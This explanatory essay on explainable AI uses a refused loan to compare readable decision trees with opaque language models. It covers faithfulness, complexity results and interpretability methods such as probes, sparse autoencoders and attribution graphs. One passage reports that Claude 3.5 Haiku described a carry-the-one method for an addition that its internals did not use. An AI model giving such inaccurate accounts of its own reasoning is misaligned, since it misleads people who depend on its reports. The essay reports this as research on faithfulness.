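# Explaining the decisions of generative AI: opaque models, readable models such as decision trees, and when a decision needs reasons

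## What it means to explain an algorithm's decision

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to show people why a computer program reached a particular result. Researchers first worked on the problem for expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s whose if-then rules people wrote by hand. The work then slowed for a long time. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, attributes its revival to evidence that people were declining to use AI systems on ethical grounds or because they didn't trust them. By then the problem had become harder. People could read an expert system's rules, but most current systems are built by machine learning, which fits a program to past cases without anyone writing the rules.

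Suppose a person applies for a loan. Her debts come to 45% of her income, she has one late payment on record, and the lender's software refuses her. Real lenders use such facts. According to Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the inputs to credit models from FICO, an American credit-scoring company, include debt ratio and the number of late payments. The applicant writes to the lender and asks, "Why did you refuse me?"

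The reasons the lender can give her depend partly on the kind of program it uses. A model is a program that calculates an output (the refusal) from an input (her application). Training fits this calculation to data by setting numbers, called parameters, that determine its result. A decision tree is a model that applies a sequence of tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The lender's tree might have only two tests. The first checks whether debts are above 40% of income. If they aren't, the tree approves the application. If they are, the second test checks for a late payment on record, and the tree refuses the application if there is one and approves it otherwise.

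A generative model produces text, images or other content. The best-known kind, the large language model, builds text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time by computing how probable each possible next token is. A lender could paste the application into such a model and ask for a yes or a no, and the reply would look much like the tree's output. But these models typically have billions of parameters, and people do not understand how their inner workings lead to their predictions, as *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) observes. Such a model is called opaque, or a black box. The little tree is a readable model because a person can follow its whole calculation.

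### Four questions in one

Even with the decision tree, the lender has to work out what the applicant wants to know, because her question can have at least four meanings.

| What she may be asking | An answer of that kind |
|---|---|
| How does the system work in general? | "We compare every applicant's debts with their income. If debts are above 40%, we also check for late payments." |
| What caused this result? | "Your debts were 45% of your income and you had a late payment. Together those two facts led to the refusal." |
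| What would have changed it? | "With debts of 40% or less, or with no late payment, you would have got the loan." |
| What justifies it? | "Too many of our past borrowers with high debts and a late payment could not repay, and lending to them did them harm." |

The answer about what would have changed the result is called a counterfactual explanation. It is the most practical of the four for someone who still wants a loan.

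People easily confuse the cause of a decision with its justification. Miller defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how it was reached. He also cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "why" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?". Physics made planets round without any purpose, whereas somebody designed ball bearings to be round. We can ask both questions about a refused loan, because a process led to the refusal and the lender had a purpose in adopting that process. If the software had misread the applicant's income, the policy behind the 40% limit might be sound and still have nothing to do with why she was refused.

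The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data-protection regulator, asks organisations for two kinds of explanation. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes process-based explanations, which show that an organisation followed good practice in designing and running its system, from outcome-based explanations, which set out the reasoning behind a particular result. An organisation could give a long process-based explanation, with audits and lists of responsible staff, without telling an applicant what counted against her.

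An account of how the system works covers the whole model, for every applicant. An account of what caused one refusal covers only that decision, so it can be short even when the full account is long. A balanced binary decision tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 tests, but any one application passes through only ten of them. For language models, Atakishiyev and colleagues use the term "local explainability" for work on particular outputs and "mechanistic interpretability" for work on the model's internal workings.

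### Interpretable, explainable, faithful, plausible

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes sharply between "interpretable" and "explainable". An interpretable model is usually one whose form its designers have restricted so that people can understand it, for example by allowing only a few conditions. An explanation, in the usage Rudin objects to, is a second model built afterwards to reproduce most of what a black box does. Suppose the lender ran a large neural network and then fitted a small tree to its outputs. That tree might have exactly the same tests as the tree above, which made the decision itself, but here the network would have made the decision.

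Rudin distinguishes "interpretable" from "explainable" in order to argue for readable models in high-stakes decisions. Miller treats interpretability and explainability as the same thing, the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, also use the terms interchangeably. Because usage varies, it is safer to specify whether one means a readable model, which the literature often calls "inherently interpretable", or a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the model has produced its output. Jacovi and Goldberg also caution that a claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" needs to be checked. Some researchers made this claim about attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights some words of its input more than others, but later studies cast doubt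 on whether those weights reflect the model's actual reasoning.

Such a check tests whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents the process that produced the output. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a component that writes out reasons for a model's decisions after training on reasons that people wrote. Its text will resemble what people say, but nothing ties it to the model's calculation. Suppose the lender's network refused the applicant mainly because of her postcode, and a component of this kind produced a letter citing her debts. The letter is believable, and high debt is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan. She spends a year paying down her debts and applies again, and the network refuses her again. Jacovi and Goldberg write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case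 when a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with its supposed reasons.

An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produced them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race in the data, an "explanation" that relies on race could match the model's predictions fairly well, even though the model does not use race.

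The two papers disagree about how faithful an explanation must be. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a black box everywhere would be the model itself, and nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and if one explanation in ten is wrong, people cannot trust the explanations or the model behind them. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that explanations lose information, but conclude that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness instead of demanding perfection, either for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs. An average does the applicant little good, because even if she knows that 90% of the lender's letters are accurate, she cannot tell whether hers is. A measure of confidence in her own letter would help, but in 2020 Jacovi and Goldberg could only propose it as a challenge for the field.

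### Three ways to see into a model, and three things in the way

"Readable" can mean different things, because a person can understand a model in one respect and not in another. Lipton distinguishes three senses of transparency. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time, as they easily can with the lender's tree.

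Decomposability means that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning of its own. In a decision tree, the test "debts above 40% of income" has such a meaning, but "belongs to customer segment 7" does not. A reader could easily follow the steps of a tree made of tests like the second one, but could not make sense of it. Lipton cautions that some parts only look meaningful. In a model that adds up weighted inputs, for example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

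Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution for simple linear models. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could guarantee in advance that training a deep neural network would work on a new problem.

A model's type does not determine how transparent it is. A very deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. People have none of the three kinds of transparency, as Lipton also notes, but we regularly ask loan officers for their reasons and often find the answers informative.

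In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) identifies three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the character and scale of machine-learning algorithms themselves. The distinction is useful because disclosure, the standard remedy, addresses only the first.

Publishing a model solves only the problem of secrecy. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. According to Rudin, its documentation makes it appear to be a model that people could read if its owner published it. Some lenders would object that applicants who know the rules will game them. Lipton mentions borrowers who raise their credit score by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which makes them no more able to repay. Rudin replies that a system open to gaming was probably badly designed, and that improving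 one's credit score ought to mean becoming a better credit risk. That seems right for debts and late payments, but it is hard to choose only inputs that work this way.

When the obstacle is a lack of expertise, publishing a model helps an applicant only if she can read it or find someone who can. Disclosure does almost nothing when the obstacle is the model's complexity. Meta has released its LLaMA language models for anyone to download, but experts who can inspect every parameter still cannot tell why a model produced a given sentence. A lender that published its language model in full would still not have given applicants the reasons for its decisions.

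### Why a complete trace is a poor answer

A log of every multiplication that led to the refusal would be a perfectly faithful record of what the computer did. But Miller, who surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, gives good grounds for thinking that it would not be an explanation.

Miller's main finding is that explanations are contrastive. People usually want to know why something happened rather than something else they had expected, which Miller calls the foil. If Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer for somebody who expected her to leave it shut, but a bad one for somebody who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

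The right explanation for the loan applicant depends on her foil, the case she is comparing her own with. If she wants to know why she was refused when her neighbour, whose debts are also 45% of income, got a loan, the answer is her late payment, because it is the only difference between them that affects the tree's decision. If she wants to know why the lender approved her last year, when the late payment was already on her record but her debts were 35% of income, the answer is her debts. Both answers are true, but the wrong one would leave her as puzzled as before. A complete trace of the decision contains the information for both answers but doesn't show which one she needs.

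Explanations are also selective. Miller finds that people seldom expect the whole cause of an event; they pick one or two causes from a possibly endless number. Statistics are weak explanations unless they come with an underlying cause, so "applicants like you have a 23% risk of default" (an invented figure) would probably satisfy nobody. Miller therefore distinguishes explanation from causal attribution, which means extracting and displaying a chain of causes. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, partly disagree. They hold that some questions have no foil and come from plain curiosity, and that these do call for an unbroken chain of causes. An auditor looking for a fault in the software may want such a chain, though the applicant almost certainly does not.

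However, whoever selects the one or two causes to give can pick the most agreeable ones. Miller accepts that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better when the aim is to win trust. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) takes the opposite view and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue. The second view is surely the better one for a refused loan, where the lender may leave out most of the causes but should not include a false one.

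### The tests an explanation has to pass

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from Copenhagen, Sun (2026) proposes that an explanation should reflect the underlying computation as closely as possible, be understandable to users, and help them do what they are trying to do. According to the ICO guidance, people affected by a decision can use an explanation to challenge the decision or to change their behaviour and get a better result next time. Lipton argues that a challenge requires an explanation based on statements that could turn out to be false, and a way to change the decision if they do.

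Passing one of these tests is no evidence of passing another. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that supposedly highlights the words a model relied on. It actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they would rely on the model more when it was right and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

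Suppose a lender tells an applicant, "We refused you because your debts are 45% of your income and, with a late payment on record, our limit is 40%." She can understand this explanation and act on it by checking the 45%, disputing the late payment, or paying off some debt and reapplying. If the lender used the small tree, anyone can confirm that the explanation is faithful by working through two tests. If a language model produced the refusal, the explanation is just as easy to understand, but the lender has no comparable way to check whether it is true.

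## Why a language model's computation cannot be followed step by step

To check a language model's reason for a refusal, the lender might try going through the calculation for that application, as it can with the small tree. Each step is easy to follow, because the model only multiplies, adds and applies a few other simple operations. A computer can record every step, but it is hard to say what all the steps do together.

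### From a loan file to the next token

Modern large language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the main stages. The software first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. In the paper's example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which become 359, 71 and 66291. The pieces need not mean anything on their own. The model then converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers whose starting values come from training.

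Suppose the loan file contains the sentence "Her debts come to 45% of her income." At first, the vector for "45" is the same as it would be if the file had given her age as 45. Attention layers then add context. For each position in the text, an attention layer computes a score for that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to blend information from those positions into the vector. If "debts" gets a large weight, the vector at "45" carries information about debt into later layers. Each layer does this many times in parallel with different parameters. The weights depend on the text, so they change from file to file.

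A feed-forward layer then transforms the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a table of parameters, applies a non-linear function (replacing every negative number with zero, for example) and multiplies the result by a second table. The model repeats attention and feed-forward layers, typically dozens of times. A final layer turns the vector at the last position into a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

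p(token) = e^z(token) / (sum of e^z over all tokens)

If the only likely tokens were "Refuse", with a score of 2, and "Approve", with a score of 1, their probabilities would be about 73% and 27%. The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the calculation again to get the next one, so a 300-token letter takes 300 rounds.

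### Counting the operations

Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral AI released in October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only 52 billion of them for any one token (Mistral, 2026). The rest are inactive because the model contains 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and uses only four of them plus one shared expert at each step (news.at, *Mistral Large 4*).

Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 104 billion operations per token. Reading a loan file of 2,000 tokens and writing an answer of 300 therefore takes about 2.4 × 10^14 operations. A person doing one every second without a break would need about 7.6 million years. The documentation for the preview version listed 49 billion active parameters, according to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026), which would give 2.25 × 10^14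 operations and a little over 7 million years. Both estimates leave out the additional operations for attention, which compares positions in the text with one another. A text of 2,300 tokens has about 2.6 million pairs of positions, and the comparisons recur throughout the model.

We can't conclude much from these numbers alone, because a computation can have many steps and still be easy to explain. A large company's payroll run also takes an enormous number of machine operations, but each employee's net pay is gross pay minus tax and pension contribution, and anyone who doubts a payslip can check it by hand with the tax table.

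Some researchers measure readability by counting a model's parts. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) proposes decision complexity, which is the number of nodes in a decision tree (tests plus leaves) or the number of connections in a neural network. The lender's tree has a decision complexity of 5. The measure is useful for comparing models that a person would have to work through in full, but it doesn't account for cases like the payroll, where a short rule makes working through the steps unnecessary.

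Nobody has a comparably short and accurate description of how a large language model processes a loan application. The model predicts which token is likely to come next, but that is true whether it approves or refuses the loan, so it doesn't explain the decision.

### Why there is no short rule to read off

A payroll program has a short description because a programmer started with a rule, wrote it in code, and probably named one of the quantities "gross pay". Training a language model instead repeatedly adjusts its parameters so that it predicts the next token of its training text a little better, and a parameter can end up with any value that helps. Keller and Eisenmann point out that people understand the hardware, the sequence of matrix multiplications and the training objective very well, yet cannot predict from these what the finished model will be able to do.

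Some units (individual numbers in a vector) respond to recognisable things, but a concept such as high debts or late payments is generally spread over many units, and those units usually help represent other concepts too. One reason is that a model can represent more concepts than it has units, which researchers call superposition.

A small example shows how this can work. Suppose a model has two units and has to represent three facts: high debts, a late payment and a recent change of job. It can give each fact its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

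- high debts: (1, 0)
- late payment: (−0.5, 0.87)
- change of job: (−0.5, −0.87)

To test for a fact, the model multiplies the values of the two units by that fact's two numbers and adds the results. If only high debts are present, the test for high debts gives 1 and the other two tests give −0.5. Replacing negative results with zero removes these false signals, so two units can handle three facts. But if high debts and a late payment are both present, the units hold (0.5, 0.87) and the tests for those two facts each give only 0.5. The method works well when few of the facts occur together, which is usual because most concepts are absent from most texts. However, it makes the model hard to read, because the first unit changes with all three facts and the ones present can't be identified from its value alone.

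Non-linear functions add another difficulty because the effect of one number can depend on others. For example, a unit might compute max(0, debts + late payment − 1), where each fact counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. This unit outputs 1 for the loan applicant, but would output 0 if either fact were missing. If we measure a fact's contribution by how much the output falls without it, each fact contributes 100%, and the total is 200%. A single unit like this is still easy to describe, because it checks for both facts, as the tree does. But in a transformer, the output of such a unit feeds into many others, which combine it with further signals in the same way, layer after layer.

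### Questions that are hard even for a computer

A computer might be able to answer the applicant's questions by searching through the model's behaviour, even if that behaviour is too complicated to describe briefly. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how hard such searches are. They treated a model as a function that takes a list of yes-or-no facts and returns yes or no. They compared decision trees with neural networks and with linear models, which add up weighted inputs and check the total against a threshold.

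Suppose the lender records three facts: whether debts are above 40% of income, whether there is a late payment, and whether the applicant has recently changed jobs. The tree ignores the third. Barceló and colleagues' questions would then have these answers for the refused applicant:

- How few facts would have to change to reverse the decision? One.
- Do high debts and a late payment settle the result, whatever the third fact is? Yes, so together they are a "sufficient reason". High debts alone are not.
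- How small can a sufficient reason be? Two facts.
- If debts are high, how many of the four combinations of the other facts lead to approval? Two.

For larger models, the time that a computer needs depends on the type of model.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | quick | quick | hard (NP-complete) |
| Whether given facts are a sufficient reason | quick | quick | hard (coNP-complete) |
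| Smallest sufficient reason | hard (NP-complete) | quick | harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Number of combinations approved | quick | hard (#P-complete) | hard (#P-complete) |

"Quick" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The labels in brackets name classes of problems for which nobody has found a quick general method. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it, so the contrast between quick and hard depends on that assumption.

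In a decision tree, a computer can find the smallest change that would give an applicant the answer she wants by working from the leaves back to the first test. It gives each leaf a 0 if its answer is the one she wants and infinity if it isn't. At each test, it adds 1 to the branch she could reach only if that fact about her were different, then keeps the lower of the two branches' numbers. In the lender's tree, the test for a late payment gets 1, because the other branch leads to approval and reaching it requires one change. The first test also gets 1, because lower debts would lead straight to approval. The computer visits each part of the tree once, so even a tree with a million leaves takes little time.

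This shortcut isn't available for neural networks in general. Barceló and colleagues show that a network can reproduce any logical formula, so a quick way to count the combinations a network approves would also count the solutions of any formula, which is a standard hard problem. The simplest alternative is to try every combination, and 50 yes-or-no facts have about 10^15 of them. They also find evidence that deeper networks are harder to analyze. Under a further unproved assumption, finding the smallest change is strictly harder with 36 layers than with 6, for networks whose parameters have a limited number of digits.

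Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, extend the comparison to explanations of a whole model. They prove that only one minimal set of features settles the result for every possible applicant, whereas a single decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons. As a result, finding the smallest sufficient set is quick for a whole tree, even though it is hard for one decision. For neural networks, the whole-model problem is also easier than the single-decision problem, but it is still hard. The number of reasons for one decision also matters to the applicant, because a lender with thousands of true, minimal reasons to choose from could give the one that suits it best.

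A more encouraging result of theirs is that we can find out whether changing a single named fact would reverse a decision by changing that fact and running the network again. An applicant's question, "Would you have approved me without the late payment?", is therefore easy to answer, at least when the late payment is a separate yes-or-no input. The searches become hard when they have to cover combinations of facts.

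Some models made of several smaller ones are easier to explain than others. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) finds that a computer can quickly work out various kinds of explanation for a combination of a few decision trees, but not for a combination of a few linear models.

### What worst-case results leave open

All these results describe the worst case. They show that, if the usual assumptions hold, no method can answer the hard questions quickly and exactly for every network. The same questions may still be easy to answer for a particular network. For example, a network with 20 yes-or-no inputs has only 1,048,576 possible input combinations, and an ordinary computer can try them all. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for the properties that make a model hard to interpret in practice.

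The theorems also don't directly cover a transformer that writes letters, since they deal with simpler networks that answer yes or no. Trying every input is hopeless for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^10,000 possible files of 2,000 tokens. But a large number of possible inputs doesn't by itself make a computation impossible to describe, since the payroll also has many possible inputs and people could still describe it.

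Computing time is also a poor measure of how easily people can understand a model. A computer can quickly find the smallest change to an input that would alter the decision of a tree with a million leaves, but no person could read that tree. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is computationally hard for trees in general, yet anyone can find it in the lender's tree at a glance. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one. Their results are a good reason to distrust anyone who promises exact explanations for every neural network, but they don't rule out approximate explanations or methods that work on particular networks.

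### The same file, a different answer

The lender's tree makes the same decision each time it runs on the same file, so an explanation of that decision stays true. A language model may make a different decision when it runs again, because its words can be drawn at random according to their probabilities. If "Refuse" has a probability of 73% and "Approve" has the other 27%, about 27 of every 100 runs on the identical file will begin with "Approve". A complete answer to "Why did you refuse me?" would have to mention the random draw.

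The lender can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, a number that the software divides the scores by before softmax turns them into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Refuse" in the example rises from 73% to 88%. At zero, by convention, the software always takes the most probable token. Small differences in the scores can remain even then, because computers round numbers and the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A busy server may group its calculations differently at different times. When two tokens are almost tied, the resulting rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

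Updates can cause larger changes. Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and then trained it for three more weeks. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of completing tasks by typing commands, rose from 28% to 41% in that time. A customer may not notice that the model has changed. When Mistral released Large 2 in 2024, the programmer Simon Willison found that he didn't need to update his software, because the company had already pointed the address "mistral-large-latest" at the new model. Companies also retire old versions. Mistral's page for Large 3 (2025) now gives 31 October 2026 as the model's deprecation date and directs users to Large 4. An applicant who complained a few months after her refusal might get an explanation from a different model.

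Published parameters make a decision easier to reproduce. According to news.at, anyone has been able to download Large 4's parameters since 29 October 2026, although Lautier notes that even a compressed version needs four data-centre processors. A lender could keep its own copy, fix the software and the sequence of random numbers, and then reproduce the refusal exactly and record every operation.

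Publishing the model's parameters, as Meta did with its LLaMA models, would still not make the refusal understandable. Reading 1.05 trillion parameters at one per second would take about 33,000 years, and the reader would still not know what the parameters do together.

### Can we explain a language model as we explain a gas?

It might be possible to explain a language model at a level far above its parameters, without accounting for every operation. Physicists explain the behaviour of gases this way. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, and nobody tracks them. Physicists can still explain why a sealed container's pressure rises with its temperature by using a law that relates pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas.

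This is a good objection to the argument from numbers alone. It is also normal to study information-processing machines at a higher level. Keller and Eisenmann recall the neuroscientist David Marr's proposal that fully understanding such a system requires three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The payroll rule belongs to the middle level, and people can use it without knowing about transistors.

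But physicists can derive the gas law from the motion of the molecules, and they know roughly when it stops working, for example when a gas is close to turning into liquid. The law works because pressure is an average over an enormous number of collisions, in which the differences between individual molecules cancel out. A language model's parameters are not interchangeable in this way, because training gave them different values that affect the result. The applicant is also asking about a single decision, and the gas law doesn't describe the path of a single molecule.

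A higher-level description of a language model may still be possible, but somebody has to find one and show that it is faithful. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024) studies one candidate, a small decision tree that approximates a more complex model. If a small tree agreed with the language model on every loan file, it would predict the lender's decisions perfectly, but it might not describe how the model reached them, as Rudin's example of race and rearrest illustrates.

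Researchers have found parts of the procedure language models use for certain narrow tasks, but according to *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the field still lacks "a unified mechanistic theory" of how these models reason in several steps. The survey also shows how a plausible description of a model can be wrong. In one arithmetic experiment, models appeared to work through the steps of a problem until researchers shuffled the order of the statements and performance collapsed. The models had often been treating the order of the operations as if it made no difference, which gave the right answers as long as the problems followed a fixed template. A lender that relied on a description like this could be wrong about the first unusual applicant, even if it had been right about its usual ones.

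## What researchers can read inside a language model

When a language model reads a loan file, it computes a vector for each token at each layer. Researchers call the numbers in these vectors activations, and anyone who runs the model can save them. It is much harder to find out what they stand for and which of them affected the decision to refuse the loan. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have developed several methods for this.

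### Probes

A probe is a small calculation that tests activations for one concept, which the researcher must choose beforehand. Suppose the lender wants to know whether its language model registers late payments. It runs the model on files with and without a late payment and saves the activations from the same layer each time. If the layer had only two units, their average values might be (0.2, 0.9) for files with a late payment and (0.4, 0.1) for the rest. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives the probe, (−0.2, 0.8).

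To test the refused applicant's file, the lender multiplies each of the file's two activations by the matching number in the probe and adds the results. The averages for the two groups score 0.68 and 0, so the midpoint, 0.34, is a natural cut-off. If her activations are (0.3, 0.7), her score is 0.5, and the probe correctly indicates a late payment. The lender would check the probe by counting its mistakes on files that weren't used to build it.

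Even a perfect probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, demonstrated the difference on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and found the concept "Spanish" in its activations both when it had to name the language and when it only had to continue the text. When they replaced this concept with "French", the model named French as the language of the passage but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

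Probes take little enough computation to run on every loan file, but they can't reveal a reason that nobody thought to test for. If the model refused the applicant because of her postcode, probes for debts and late payments would give accurate results and miss the cause.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds candidate concepts without a list prepared in advance. It is a second network, which researchers train to take in the language model's activations, describe them as a combination of features, and rebuild the activations from that description. Because of superposition, the features outnumber the model's units. Training makes this total as small as possible:

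loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Here x is the vector of activations, x̂ is the reconstruction, and each f is the strength of one feature and can't be negative. The first term, the reconstruction error, is the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂ at each unit. The second term, the sparsity penalty, discourages descriptions that use many features, and researchers choose λ to set its weight. Some versions use a different penalty for the same purpose.

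The earlier example of three facts in two units shows why both terms are necessary. The directions were (1, 0) for high debts, (−0.5, 0.87) for a late payment and (−0.5, −0.87) for a change of job, and the refused applicant's units hold (0.5, 0.87). Suppose the autoencoder has learned these directions and λ is 0.1. It could describe her activations in various ways:

| High debts | Late payment | Change of job | Reconstruction error | Penalty | Total |
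|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

The description in the second row rebuilds the activations perfectly but includes a change of job that never happened, which increases the penalty. The third row leaves out the late payment, which increases the reconstruction error. The correct description has the lowest total. If λ were 1, however, its total would be 2, while switching off every feature would give a total of only about 1, so the autoencoder would identify no features.

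Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in this objective rewards features that people can understand. A person or another model has to name each feature afterwards by looking at the texts in which it is most active. Researchers usually check whether the name predicts where else the feature will be active, but a name can pass this check because it describes something that merely tends to occur alongside the real trigger.

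A feature can also be narrower than its name suggests. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a related kind of network and wrote twelve prompts that a model completed with the word "during". They found many features that promoted the word, but none was active on all twelve. Similarly, a feature the lender named "late payment" might respond to late card payments but not to late rent.

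For the applicant, the output would be a list of the concepts that were active while the model read her file. The list might include high debts, a late payment and the fact that the text is a loan application, but it would not show which of these led to the refusal.

### Attribution graphs and interventions

An attribution graph traces how strongly features influence one another and the next token. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues first train a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, the replacement uses features and is trained with a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, but it predicts the layers' output from their input. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has up to 30 million features.

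For a given text, researchers keep the attention weights that the original model computed and add "error nodes" to cover what the features fail to reproduce. With attention fixed, the influences on a feature add up. A "refuse" feature in the lender's model might get 0.6 from high debts and 0.5 from a late payment, and lose 0.2 because of a steady job, for a total of 0.9. Even a short prompt can produce millions of these influences, so software removes the weakest and researchers group similar features by hand.

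The graph describes the replacement model, which may have learned to produce the same results in a different way from the original. To check whether the original works as the graph suggests, researchers suppress or replace some of its features and see whether its output changes as predicted. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

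This is much better evidence than a convincing graph alone, because the graph led to a prediction that could have failed. Šekrst and Geld note that the features still come from the replacement, so some doubt remains about them.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test because researchers can try every case. To find out what each feature responds to, Lindsey and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then traced how the model gets 95 for 36 + 59.

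In simplified form, the graph has two parallel routes. On one, the model estimates the size of the answer. Features for the approximate size of the two numbers activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for a sum near 92. The other route gives the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which works like an entry in a memorised addition table and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The two results combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

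Ameisen and colleagues tested these routes by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6. The features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Only the last digit was wrong, which fits the idea of separate routes. The exact digits are harder to explain. The model might have reached 98 by adding 9 to 9, but the same reasoning predicts 92 when the 9 is suppressed, and the model answered 91.

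Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph contains no such procedure. The researchers traced the answer again in the longer conversation and found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training gave it a different method for adding.

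### From a sum to a loan file

Lindsey and colleagues could run the model on every sum, but nobody can run one on every possible loan file. Of the cases they studied, the closest to a loan decision is a medical one. They described a woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain on the upper right side of her abdomen, and asked for one other symptom to check. Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, features for the pregnancy and, to a lesser extent, the blood pressure were the strongest inputs to features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

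An applicant would learn a lot from a similar result that led from her debts and late payment through "high risk" to "refuse". But Lindsey and colleagues chose a textbook case. They also tried a less obvious one, about a man with shortness of breath, and couldn't tell from the graph whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against another. They report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

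The graphs take the attention weights as given, so they don't explain why the model attended to one part of the text rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended and offered three dates. In the graph, the answer "B" came mainly from a feature that was active on the text after option B. The graph didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year, because that part of the computation went through attention. A lender's prompt that asks a model to choose between "approve" and "refuse" has much the same form, so its graph could have the same gap.

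The graphs also leave out inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default until something familiar suppresses them. If the lender's model similarly tended to refuse loans by default, and a feature for a long record of repaid loans suppressed that tendency, the applicant might be refused because that feature was inactive. The graph would not show it.

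Making a graph smaller also makes it less complete. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measured how much of the influence on the important parts of a graph came from features still included in it. The score, from 0 to 1, was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. A person could read the 27-node graph but would miss much of what led to the answer.

The work is slow, too. According to Lindsey and colleagues, when the method works, a trained person usually has a clear overall picture of a graph within one to two hours, and checking it can take longer. A lender that refused 1,000 people a day would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours of specialist work every day. If a quarter of the graphs were satisfying, 750 of those people would still have no explanation. Each graph also traces only one token, so it would cover the word "Refuse" but not any reasoning the model wrote before it.

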